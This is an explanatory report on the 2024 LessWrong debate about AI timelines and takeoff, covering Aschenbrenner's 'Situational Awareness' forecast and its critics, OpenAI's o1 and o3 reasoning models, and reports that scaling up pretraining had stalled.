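# The 2024 debate on LessWrong about AI timelines and takeoff, from "Situational Awareness" to o3

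## The forecast in "Situational Awareness" and how LessWrong received it (June to August 2024)

LessWrong is an online forum where people have written about reasoning since 2009 and, increasingly, about artificial intelligence. Many of its regulars think advanced AI could kill everyone, so they care about when it will arrive. They call a forecast of that date a timeline, usually for AGI (artificial general intelligence), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do remotely. Takeoff is the period after that, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people argue mostly about how fast it will be. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gives even odds that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to plainly beating the top human geniuses in 90% of fields in less than four years.

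The systems in question are language models. In 2024, most of the computing power used to make one went into pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and predicts each next one. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Larger models trained on more text predict better, and they have also tended to be better at coding and exam questions.

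Informed people already disagreed widely about timelines. *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka, Cotra and colleagues published on LessWrong in November 2023, included median forecasts of how many years it would take before AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI said 40.

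Much of that gap came from how far each of them trusted one forecasting method, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and when someone will have it. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from this method. Erdil gave it a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters, and saw no other clear path to AGI if it failed. According to a later review of the dialogue, progress had been faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had looked somewhat too aggressive. "Situational Awareness", which set off the next year's argument, makes the same kind of forecast, and its position is closest to Kokotajlo's.

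### Counting the OOMs

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. OpenAI alleged that he had leaked information, which he disputes. That June, he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), about 165 pages on what he expected over the next decade. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

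Aschenbrenner adds up orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a tenfold gain counts as 1 and a roughly threefold gain as 0.5. He counts gains in the raw computing power used for training and in algorithmic efficiency. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, for example, counts as 1 OOM. He calls the combined total effective compute.

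Aschenbrenner starts with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4×10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵, which he gives as a 3,000- to 10,000-fold increase, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He adds another 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms. That figure is less certain because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where the research was mostly public, the computing power needed for a given result fell by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars.

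Aschenbrenner also uses prices to estimate algorithmic progress. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable. The cost of running a model rises roughly with its size, and under the scaling rules of the time, a model's size should grow by half as many OOMs as its effective compute. If the price stayed the same, about half the growth in effective compute must have come from better algorithms. Aschenbrenner calls this calculation naive, and it is, because prices also reflect profit margins and techniques for serving models cheaply, but the result is consistent with the trend.

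The table below gives the sums for the four years after GPT-4. The "trend" column extends both historical rates, and the split in the "best guess" column follows from his totals.

| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | To end of 2027: low | Trend | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

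Two trends of 0.5 OOMs a year give 4 OOMs over four years, a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner's headline figure is 100,000. His best guess for algorithms is only the trend value of 2 OOMs, so the extra factor of ten has to come from hardware, which would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls that cluster "plausible", but thinks one costing tens of billions, which would supply 2 OOMs, is very likely. The trends alone therefore give a slightly smaller jump than the lowest estimate of the previous one. The previous jump also included a one-time gain of 2 OOMs in about a year, when OpenAI went from a smallish experiment for GPT-2 to filling a whole data centre for GPT-3.

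At 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a missing OOM delays the forecast by only a year, so the same argument then gives 2028.

The remaining ingredient is what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling, changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One such change was training on human ratings. In OpenAI's tests, people liked a small model with that training as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. Letting a model write out its steps improved results on mathematics problems by more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. The evaluation group METR used the same GPT-4 base model throughout and saw success on its set of agent tasks rise from 5% to nearly 40% as post-training, tools and supporting software improved. Aschenbrenner leaves these gains out of his totals, saying only that they are roughly similar in size to the others. He expects further unhobbling to turn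 the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that knows its company, operates a computer as people do and can think for a long time before answering.

Aschenbrenner then translates OOMs into abilities. He suggests that GPT-2 was something like a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. Another jump of the same size would reach the level of a PhD or an expert. He admits the analogy is highly imperfect, but his forecast depends mostly on it, because counting OOMs doesn't establish how many of them separate GPT-4 from an AI researcher.

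Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI also varies somewhat. He sometimes means a system that could fully do an AI researcher's job, and sometimes one that can do basically every job that people can do remotely. The first is narrower than this report's definition. He treats the difference as minor because he expects automated researchers to overcome whatever obstacles remain. A later section discusses that claim.

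Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the internet might run out of useful text, and in that case he saw "a very real chance" of a stall. In an addendum, he argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. He expected growth to slow because spending cannot rise much past a trillion-dollar cluster, chips can specialise for AI only once, and most of the talented people will already have joined the field. He estimated that the world would pass through more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s and then progress very slowly, so AGI would either arrive during the rapid growth or possibly take decades.

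### Objections to the forecast

The bluntest complaint came from the EA Forum, LessWrong's sister site for people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). One critic there called the OOM a made-up unit, nebulous and impossible to measure, and asked whether the vertical axis of the essay's charts stood for computing power, better algorithms or capability. Another reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner does define it, as effective compute, and that anyone can count arithmetic operations. The critic replied that the operations can be measured, but not the mixture that makes up effective compute.

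Both have a point. The unit is well defined for hardware, and reasonably well defined for algorithms if models are compared on a fixed test. It has no agreed meaning for unhobbling, and the labels beside the scale, which run from preschooler to PhD, are not measurements. The same critic made a better argument about those labels, which was that a preschooler can learn almost anything, including how to become a researcher, while GPT-2 could not learn in that way. Comparing only what each can do today leaves out the ability to learn, which is what makes the preschooler's future predictable.

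Joe Rogero (2024) summarized the essay shortly after joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades. In *Situational Awareness Summarized, Part 1*, Rogero asked whether the essay counts some gains twice, since some of the measured algorithmic progress might come from written-out reasoning or training on human ratings, which Aschenbrenner also lists under unhobbling. Double counting probably has little effect on the half-OOM trend, because Epoch AI's estimate for language models is based on how well they predict text, which those techniques do not improve. It weakens the supporting evidence from prices and mathematics scores more, because the models compared there already used these techniques.

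Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* later explained that "algorithmic progress" includes gains from better data, which makes the name something of a misnomer. If so, extending the algorithmic progress trend to 2027 assumes that data will also keep improving, and data was the input that most worried Aschenbrenner. He cited optimistic insiders on that point, but Rogero was unimpressed, arguing that a chief executive who told investors that scaling had hit a wall would not keep the job for long.

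Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, questioned Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high schooler in a review also titled *Situational Awareness* (2024). He reckoned that the comparison might overrate GPT-4's long-term planning by about five orders of magnitude, though it seemed somewhat reasonable by other measures. He also suspected that the algorithmic trend was partly due to a burst of easy improvements between 2019 and 2022. But he decided that automating AI research depended less on long-term planning than he had first thought. He also thought Aschenbrenner might be overestimating the distance from a smart high schooler to an assistant AI researcher, which would partly offset overrating GPT-4. He declined to bet much against Aschenbrenner's date and called him overconfident but "well over half right".

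Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes newsletters on AI, was harder to persuade. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he was torn over the word "unhobbling" because asking what a system could do with the right help is useful, particularly for judging its dangers, but doesn't show that the system had the ability all along. In his review of the essay, he was less confident than Aschenbrenner that the trend lines would stay straight, or that they would mean in practice what Aschenbrenner took them to mean. But he thought that if drop-in workers did arrive, the essay's timetable for what came next was strangely slow.

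Some readers on LessWrong doubted that a chatbot was close to being an agent. One wrote that Aschenbrenner's passage on longer thinking restated the problem without solving it. In December, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the same reader added that Aschenbrenner had evidently known more than he could say. Outside the forums, Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the law and security publication Lawfare, that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

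### Alignment and the race with China

For most of LessWrong, the contentious claims were about AI safety and national policy rather than the date. Aschenbrenner argues that current methods of controlling models will fail once models become more capable than the people judging their behavior, because the methods rely on those judgments. He expects muddling through to work anyway, largely by having the first automated researchers work on the problem, though he calls this "in some sense a terrible plan" and possibly the only one available. He also thinks that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything) will gain a decisive military advantage. He therefore wants the United States to secure its labs, stay ahead of China and eventually bring the work under a government project.

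Rob Bensinger of MIRI largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about the technology. He found many holes in the argument but accepted that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away rather than 50. They disagreed about whether anyone could control it. Bensinger argued that Aschenbrenner's plan needs scientific breakthroughs within months, in a field that had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, and needs a large bureaucracy to judge correctly which breakthroughs to trust. He wanted an international ban on building smarter-than-human AI. As a first step, he proposed confining advanced AI development to a few monitored computing clusters, on equal terms for every country that signed. He observed that governments ban things all the time, and argued that a ban would require much less of them than Aschenbrenner's plan.

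Aschenbrenner had already dismissed a treaty as "fanciful". He argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive, so each side would have every reason to break out of the agreement and to fear that the other was about to. Bensinger replied that China had shown little interest in AGI so far and might well prefer no race to one it expected to lose. I think the real disagreement, which a commenter identified, is over how likely catastrophe is by default. Aschenbrenner had put it at around 5% the year before. Someone who believes that will worry most about wasting years on a treaty that fails, while someone at 90%, the figure the commenter gave for MIRI, will worry most about the race. The two men roughly agree about timelines, so checking the OOMs can't settle this disagreement.

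Mowshowitz examined which of the essay's claims the others depended on. He found that nearly all of them depended on the forecast of capabilities, though whether it came true in 2027 or 2029 changed little. If that forecast held and alignment proved much harder than Aschenbrenner supposed, his verdict was "Oh no." He agreed most strongly about security at the labs and about building more power plants in America, both sensible policies even if AGI is a long way off. He also thought the case for racing had a flaw in its decision theory. Aschenbrenner treats China's behaviour as a given and asks how best to respond, but if leaders in both countries reason this way, their reasoning helps produce the race.

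Gideon Futerman made that thought the centre of a long July post, *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). The post draws on securitisation theory, a school of international relations that studies how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival, so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. Nathan Sears had examined ten threats to humanity as a whole, from atomic weapons to biodiversity loss, and found that states tend to fail to deal with such threats when they describe them mainly in terms of national security rather than common danger. Plans for international control of atomic energy failed this way in the 1940s, while the response to the ozone hole, which was framed as a common danger, succeeded. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to everyone,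 and 3 concerned a race with China. On this reading, Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the race he says he is only describing.

Word counts show what the essay emphasises, but not that it changed anyone's policy. Sears's cases don't show how often the language caused the failure and how often it only accompanied an existing rivalry. A commenter also objected that it is a factual claim that AI will matter to national security, and that if the claim is true, it seems odd to blame someone for making it. Still, others shared the worry. Another LessWrong post made much the same case under the motto "Maps pull the territory". McCluskey saw little evidence that China could match American computing power by 2028, but after reading the essay he raised his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 12% to 15%, mainly because a close arms race now seemed more likely.

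### Checking the numbers

Nathan Delisle's *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, posted on LessWrong on 23 June 2025, compared the essay's growth rates with public data and concluded that they mostly held up. The details are less favorable to the essay than that conclusion suggests.

Delisle's line for computing power starts at GPT-4's 2.1×10²⁵ operations and rises by half an OOM a year. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about a third of an OOM above the line. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an OOM below it, on rough estimates. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, was furthest off, at 5.2×10²⁵ operations compared with about 3×10²⁶ on the line. Delisle suggests that overheads such as communication between chips might close much of that gap, but they could do so only if they are not also added to GPT-4's figure.

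I think Delisle's check on algorithms uses the wrong time period. He multiplies together published gains from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), from designs that use only part of the model for each token, and from cleaner data, and gets a total gain of between 3.5-fold and 10-fold. He spreads this over "the 15 months since GPT-4" to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, in line with Aschenbrenner's forecast of half an OOM a year. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 27 months before the check. Over 27 months the same gains amount to roughly 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, a bit under the forecast. A commenter also warned that new optimisers rarely deliver the savings their inventors advertise. But the labs keep their best methods secret, so a tally of published ones may well miss a good deal.

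Delisle estimates unhobbling at 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and calls the method unrigorous. This supports the EA Forum critic, at least on this part of the scale, because a range that wide would be compatible with almost any forecast.

The industrial predictions were easier to test. Four large technology companies were on track for about $320 billion of capital spending in 2025, not all of it on AI, compared with the forecast's interim figure of $300 billion. The largest single training runs used 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, while the essay's path implied 300,000. Microsoft passed $10 billion in annual AI revenue on schedule, in January 2025, but by June growth was slower than the predicted doubling every six months. These results don't test whether more effective compute would produce a working AI researcher, a question Delisle left out of scope.

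Later reviews have also been favourable about the trend lines. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims in March 2026 and Google's Gemini critique the results, so the substantive judgements are an AI's. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found the OOM framework "unfashionably simple" but "unusually well calibrated". *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions against evidence from mid-2026. Three were on track, which a comment under Harris's post lists as the trajectory of capabilities, the pace of scaling and capital spending. Two were too early to grade. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open.

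Aschenbrenner's one clear miss was expecting openly released models to stop being competitive. The Chinese DeepSeek V4 and Qwen models were only about three to six months behind the best, by the comment's estimate. This matters more for his policy than for his timeline. He wanted a lead of a year or two over China to allow time to make superintelligence safe, and he thought a two-month lead would leave no margin.

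## The first reasoning model and the fear that pretraining had stalled (September to November 2024)

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast in Situational Awareness could fail if the labs ran out of text to train on, a limit he called the data wall. He thought they were already close to it. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a dump of much of the internet, holds more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion, and some of that is spam. Public code comes to only a few trillion. Labs can train on the same text repeatedly, but according to research he cited, the returns fall to almost nothing after about 16 passes.

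Aschenbrenner hoped models could learn more from each page. A language model skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student stops to try the exercises, gets some wrong and tries again. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first imitated expert games and then played millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner thought labs needed an equivalent of this self-play for language models.

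He also saw a large untapped gain in test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. His table converts tokens into working time, assuming a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human work | Extra test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (GPT-4) |
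| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex to guess how much the extra thinking would help. Jones had found in 2021 that a program could match one with ten times its training compute if it used about 16 times as much compute (1.2 OOMs) for thinking during play. At that rate, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would replace about 3 OOMs of training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody knew whether the rate for Hex applied to language, and Aschenbrenner presented it only as a hypothetical. But he suspected that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors. Three months later, OpenAI released a model trained in much the same way.

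### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a long chain of thought before answering. Older models could write out their steps when asked, and OpenAI's advance was to train a model to do this well. In outline, the model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

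According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in this way to notice mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon approaches that weren't working. OpenAI didn't explain how it scored the attempts. One guess on LessWrong was that OpenAI relied heavily on automatic checks, such as running code or comparing an answer with a known solution. That would fit the results, because o1 improved most in mathematics, science and programming, while on some language tasks people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model.

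The AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in America, shows the size of the change. OpenAI's appendix gives these scores on the 2024 exams:

| Model | One attempt | Most common answer from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%. o1 reached 93% when a trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts barely raised its score, so o1's lead can't have come just from using more compute on each question.

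OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and one against test-time compute, the computing power used to answer the questions. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both, but each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing power. Raising accuracy from roughly 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much test-time compute. OpenAI left the actual amounts off the axis, so outsiders couldn't work out the cost.

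In *OpenAI o1*, LessWrong's thread on the release, one commenter calculated how a model would score if it simply tried each question many times. The calculation assumed 100 questions of increasing difficulty, N attempts at each, and a model that always recognises a correct answer when it finds one. Between 20 and 80 correct answers, the score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of N, much like OpenAI's chart. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show that o1 reasons any better than a model that guesses many times and checks its answers. However, the assumption that a model always recognises a correct answer is generous, and it often fails outside mathematics and code.

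People who tried o1-preview on their own work had mixed impressions. One commenter, who works on mathematical theories of agents, found it good at well-posed problems but lacking in research taste. He was still struck by a published sample of its reasoning in which it started to state a fact it hadn't yet worked out, then stopped to work it out. A programmer got nearly working code on the first try, but lost time on a later bug because the model kept giving an explanation that the error data had already ruled out.

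The most relevant comment in the thread for timelines was that o1 had improved greatly on science questions and programming contests but only minimally on tests of automating AI research. The latter result was uncertain because METR had only about ten days with the models and couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what they could do.

A later LessWrong post made a much bolder claim, that o1 had removed one of the last hard barriers to AGI. It repeated an argument from Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, that there is room for about eight orders of magnitude more thinking because a typical query costs about a cent and people would pay millions of dollars to solve some problems.

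### Orion and Sutskever

On 9 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly, citing Orion, the company's next large model. The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the report's main passages in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, which he also posted on LessWrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had used it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better with language, perhaps no better at coding, and possibly more expensive to run. According to Marketing AI Institute, an OpenAI employee replied the day after the report that training larger models for longer was "absolutely still a thing" and that o1 had added a second kind of scaling.

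Bloomberg soon reported a similar story, which TechCentral republished on 17 November. Its sources said that Orion did badly on coding questions it hadn't trained on, partly for lack of coding data. Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost. Similar trouble at three companies is better evidence of a common cause than one disappointing model, which could result from a botched training run. However, the sources were anonymous and gave no scores.

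The story that got the most attention on LessWrong came out between those two. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article, reported the views of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. The reporters paraphrase him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In the words they quote directly, he calls the 2010s "the age of scaling", says that everyone is now looking for the next thing, and adds, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

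Vladimir Nesov, who writes often on LessWrong about computing power, pointed out that the quoted words don't imply a plateau, and that the article doesn't make clear whether Sutskever said anything more. Another reader concluded that Reuters had misinterpreted Sutskever, but Nesov said that was not exactly his point. A third reader replied that when a credible outlet writes that someone "told" it something, it is attributing the claim to that person, even if it doesn't print the exact words. The reader who had accused Reuters of misinterpreting Sutskever then withdrew the claim.

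Sutskever probably did say something close to the paraphrase. Nesov's stronger objection was that Sutskever had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on a cluster of 100,000 top-end chips. One company's run was weak evidence anyway, and Nesov wanted to wait until several labs had tried and failed. Lovely noted that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors, so it suited him if scale mattered less.

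The same article quotes Brown as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. A given increase in thinking time replaced far more training compute in poker than in Hex, so neither game is much of a guide to how much thinking time helps a language model.

### What had stalled?

People who said AI had hit a wall could mean that the scaling laws had broken, that each improvement now cost more, or that the labs were short of data. The November reports support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

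A scaling law relates the computing power used in pretraining to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as a power of computing power C:

reducible loss = A × C^(−0.05)

Here A is a constant, and 0.05 is a typical exponent for language models. A tenfold increase in computing power, C, multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of only about 11%. The next 11% cut needs another tenfold increase. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

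The law therefore predicted rising costs, so they can't show that it has failed. A training run whose loss was clearly above the predicted line would show that, but the reports contained no loss figures. Their sources complained about usefulness, especially in coding. The law doesn't predict how useful a given drop in loss will be, so Orion could have followed it exactly and still disappointed the people who tried it.

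The evidence for a data shortage was better. Sources for both The Information and Bloomberg mentioned one, and some told The Information that training on AI-generated text had made Orion resemble older models. A shortage can also make the scaling law appear to fail, because the usual formula assumes that the supply of fresh text grows with the model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast that week that scaling laws are "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe. He would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain, and he listed running out of data among the things that could derail progress. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters or Bloomberg. Altman had recently written on Reddit that the models would keep getting better, but that agents would feel like the next giant breakthrough. He had also called the path to AGI "basically clear". Both men were raising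 money on the expectation of progress, so their confidence is weak evidence.

Lovely had predicted in June that the next generation would be a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. He now thought that returns to pretraining were levelling off, and that o1 offered a possible way around the problem, at a price. OpenAI's charts showed steady gains only because the computing power was on a logarithmic scale, and o1-preview cost six times as much as GPT-4o. He concluded that the first AI able to do advanced research might cost more than the human researchers it replaced. He also thought this could be lucky, because an AI that expensive would take longer to improve itself. (He read the training chart as showing the effect of more pretraining. OpenAI had actually plotted reinforcement learning, so the chart contained no evidence on pretraining either way.)

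Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, argued that progress looked stuck however one explained the rumours. By late 2024, some models smaller than GPT-3 performed as well as the original GPT-4, so better training methods seemed to help about as much as a tenfold increase in size. A model of GPT-4's size trained with the new methods should then have been a full generation ahead of GPT-4, but none was. If better methods do advance the frontier, the labs already had the equivalent of GPT-5 and it was underwhelming. If they only help small models catch up, for example by training on the outputs of large ones, then raw scale was the only general way forward, and judging by Orion, it didn't seem to help much. The one exception he allowed was extending o1's method to subjects where answers are hard to check.

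Nesov thought the argument overestimated the new methods. Developers had trained the small models on far more text than is efficient for their size, which makes a model cheap to run but doesn't make training more efficient. He guessed that training efficiency had improved only about threefold since GPT-4, and that the models then on sale had at most about 9 times GPT-4's effective compute. GPT-4 had used about 67 times as much raw compute as GPT-3. On those numbers, nobody had yet released a model with enough compute to test the next big step in scale. Another commenter suggested that each larger model needs its own unhobbling before its new abilities become visible, so a bigger model would look disappointing at first even if scaling was working.

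### GPT-4.5 and the return of large runs

In February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Gary Marcus took the name as an admission of failure. Marcus had been saying since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He argued that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had been good enough, and that the idea of predicting an AI's performance from its size and data was dead. He still expected AGI to arrive some day, with other ingredients added.

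Marcus was probably right that OpenAI had hoped GPT-4.5 would be GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also judges this likely. But the name GPT-4.5 roughly matched the computing power used. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times as much for each whole number in the series, and GPT-4.5 used about 10 times as much as GPT-4, which is half that increase in orders of magnitude.

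GPT-4.5's results at its release on 27 February were better than GPT-4o's but much worse than those of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports a score of 36.7% on the AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 also knew more facts than GPT-4o, and testers preferred its answers about 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers, and about six weeks later it announced that it would stop.

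In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tested whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so most of the difference between them should come from pretraining compute. The post fits a curve to their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, which scores on or above the curve. This is only moderate evidence against Marcus's claim about prediction, because the curve comes from another company's models and later training also affects benchmark scores. According to the post, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because two years of cheaper improvements had raised their expectations.

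Those cheaper improvements also explain why the labs stopped making their models much bigger. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so later training alone drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress. Epoch AI expected labs to need larger training runs again, because reasoning training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up much of their computing budgets.

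Larger pretraining runs later returned. SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, which suggests that some of Orion's trouble was specific to OpenAI. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably took 1.3×10²⁷ operations to train, about 65 times as many as the original GPT-4. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was nearly the same multiple. Some LessWrong commenters credited Mythos's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to its greater size, and concluded that people had been wrong to declare pretraining dead. They are probably right that larger runs are improving models again, but these are outsiders' estimates, and reinforcement learning had also grown, so nobody outside the labs can say how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

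Training data may still run short, but later. The same post forecasts that a 2028 model will use about 15 times the computing power of Mythos 5 and that a more efficient design will double the benefit, for a 30-fold gain in effective compute. But the model would have less than a quarter of the text it needed, and the post roughly estimates that this shortage would cut the gain to about 20-fold.

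## OpenAI's o3 and the essays on very short timelines (December 2024)

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after the reports about Orion, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI staff credited the improvement to more reinforcement learning, so o3, like o1, was weak evidence about whether pretraining had stalled. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, so for almost four months people argued over the company's own figures and one outside test.

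OpenAI estimated o3's rating at 2,727 on Codeforces, a site where programmers race to solve algorithm puzzles. That would place it roughly 175th among active human competitors. Solving puzzles faster raises a competitor's rating, so some LessWrong readers discounted the result until one of them found that OpenAI had corrected for speed. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in open-source software, o3 scored 71.7%, up from o1's 48.9%. An experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of those tasks. Most of the argument was about two other tests, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath.

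### ARC-AGI and the price of more attempts

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzle test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as measuring how well a system generalises from a few examples of an unfamiliar task. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

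The organisation that runs the test tried o3 on 100 puzzles it does not publish, at two levels of computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | $456,000 |

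The costs use a price per token that ARC Prize adopted a year later. At its original price, the cheaper run cost about $20 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that ARC Prize initially gave no price for the larger runs, only that they used about 172 times as much compute as the cheaper run.

With that 172-fold increase, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles, at nearly $40,000 for each additional one. Both settings used about 55,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. OpenAI didn't explain how it turned 1,024 attempts into one answer. Chollet guessed that a second model guided a search through possible lines of reasoning. According to a rumour on LessWrong, o3 submitted its most common answer. If so, most of its attempts at each puzzle that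 only the larger run solved were probably wrong.

o3 did far better than o1 even with six attempts, so brute force doesn't explain that result. Practice might explain some of it, because OpenAI had included about 300 of the 400 public training puzzles in o3's training data, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them to compare. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the data and that they had done no extra tuning for the test. The researcher Mike Bober-Irizar suspected that older models had struggled mainly with reading large grids. When he enlarged the grids without changing the rules, o1-mini solved 80% fewer puzzles. Some of o3's jump may therefore have come from getting better at keeping track of long inputs, which is useful but less impressive than learning new rules.

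Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and thought a smart person would score over 95%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on the original test, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. At high effort, it failed to finish most of the puzzles.

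OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from December's, so December's headline score came from a system that customers never got. The released model had less test-time compute, no direct training on ARC puzzles and extra tuning for chat. Any of these differences could have lowered its score, so comparing the two scores can't show how much training on the puzzles had helped.

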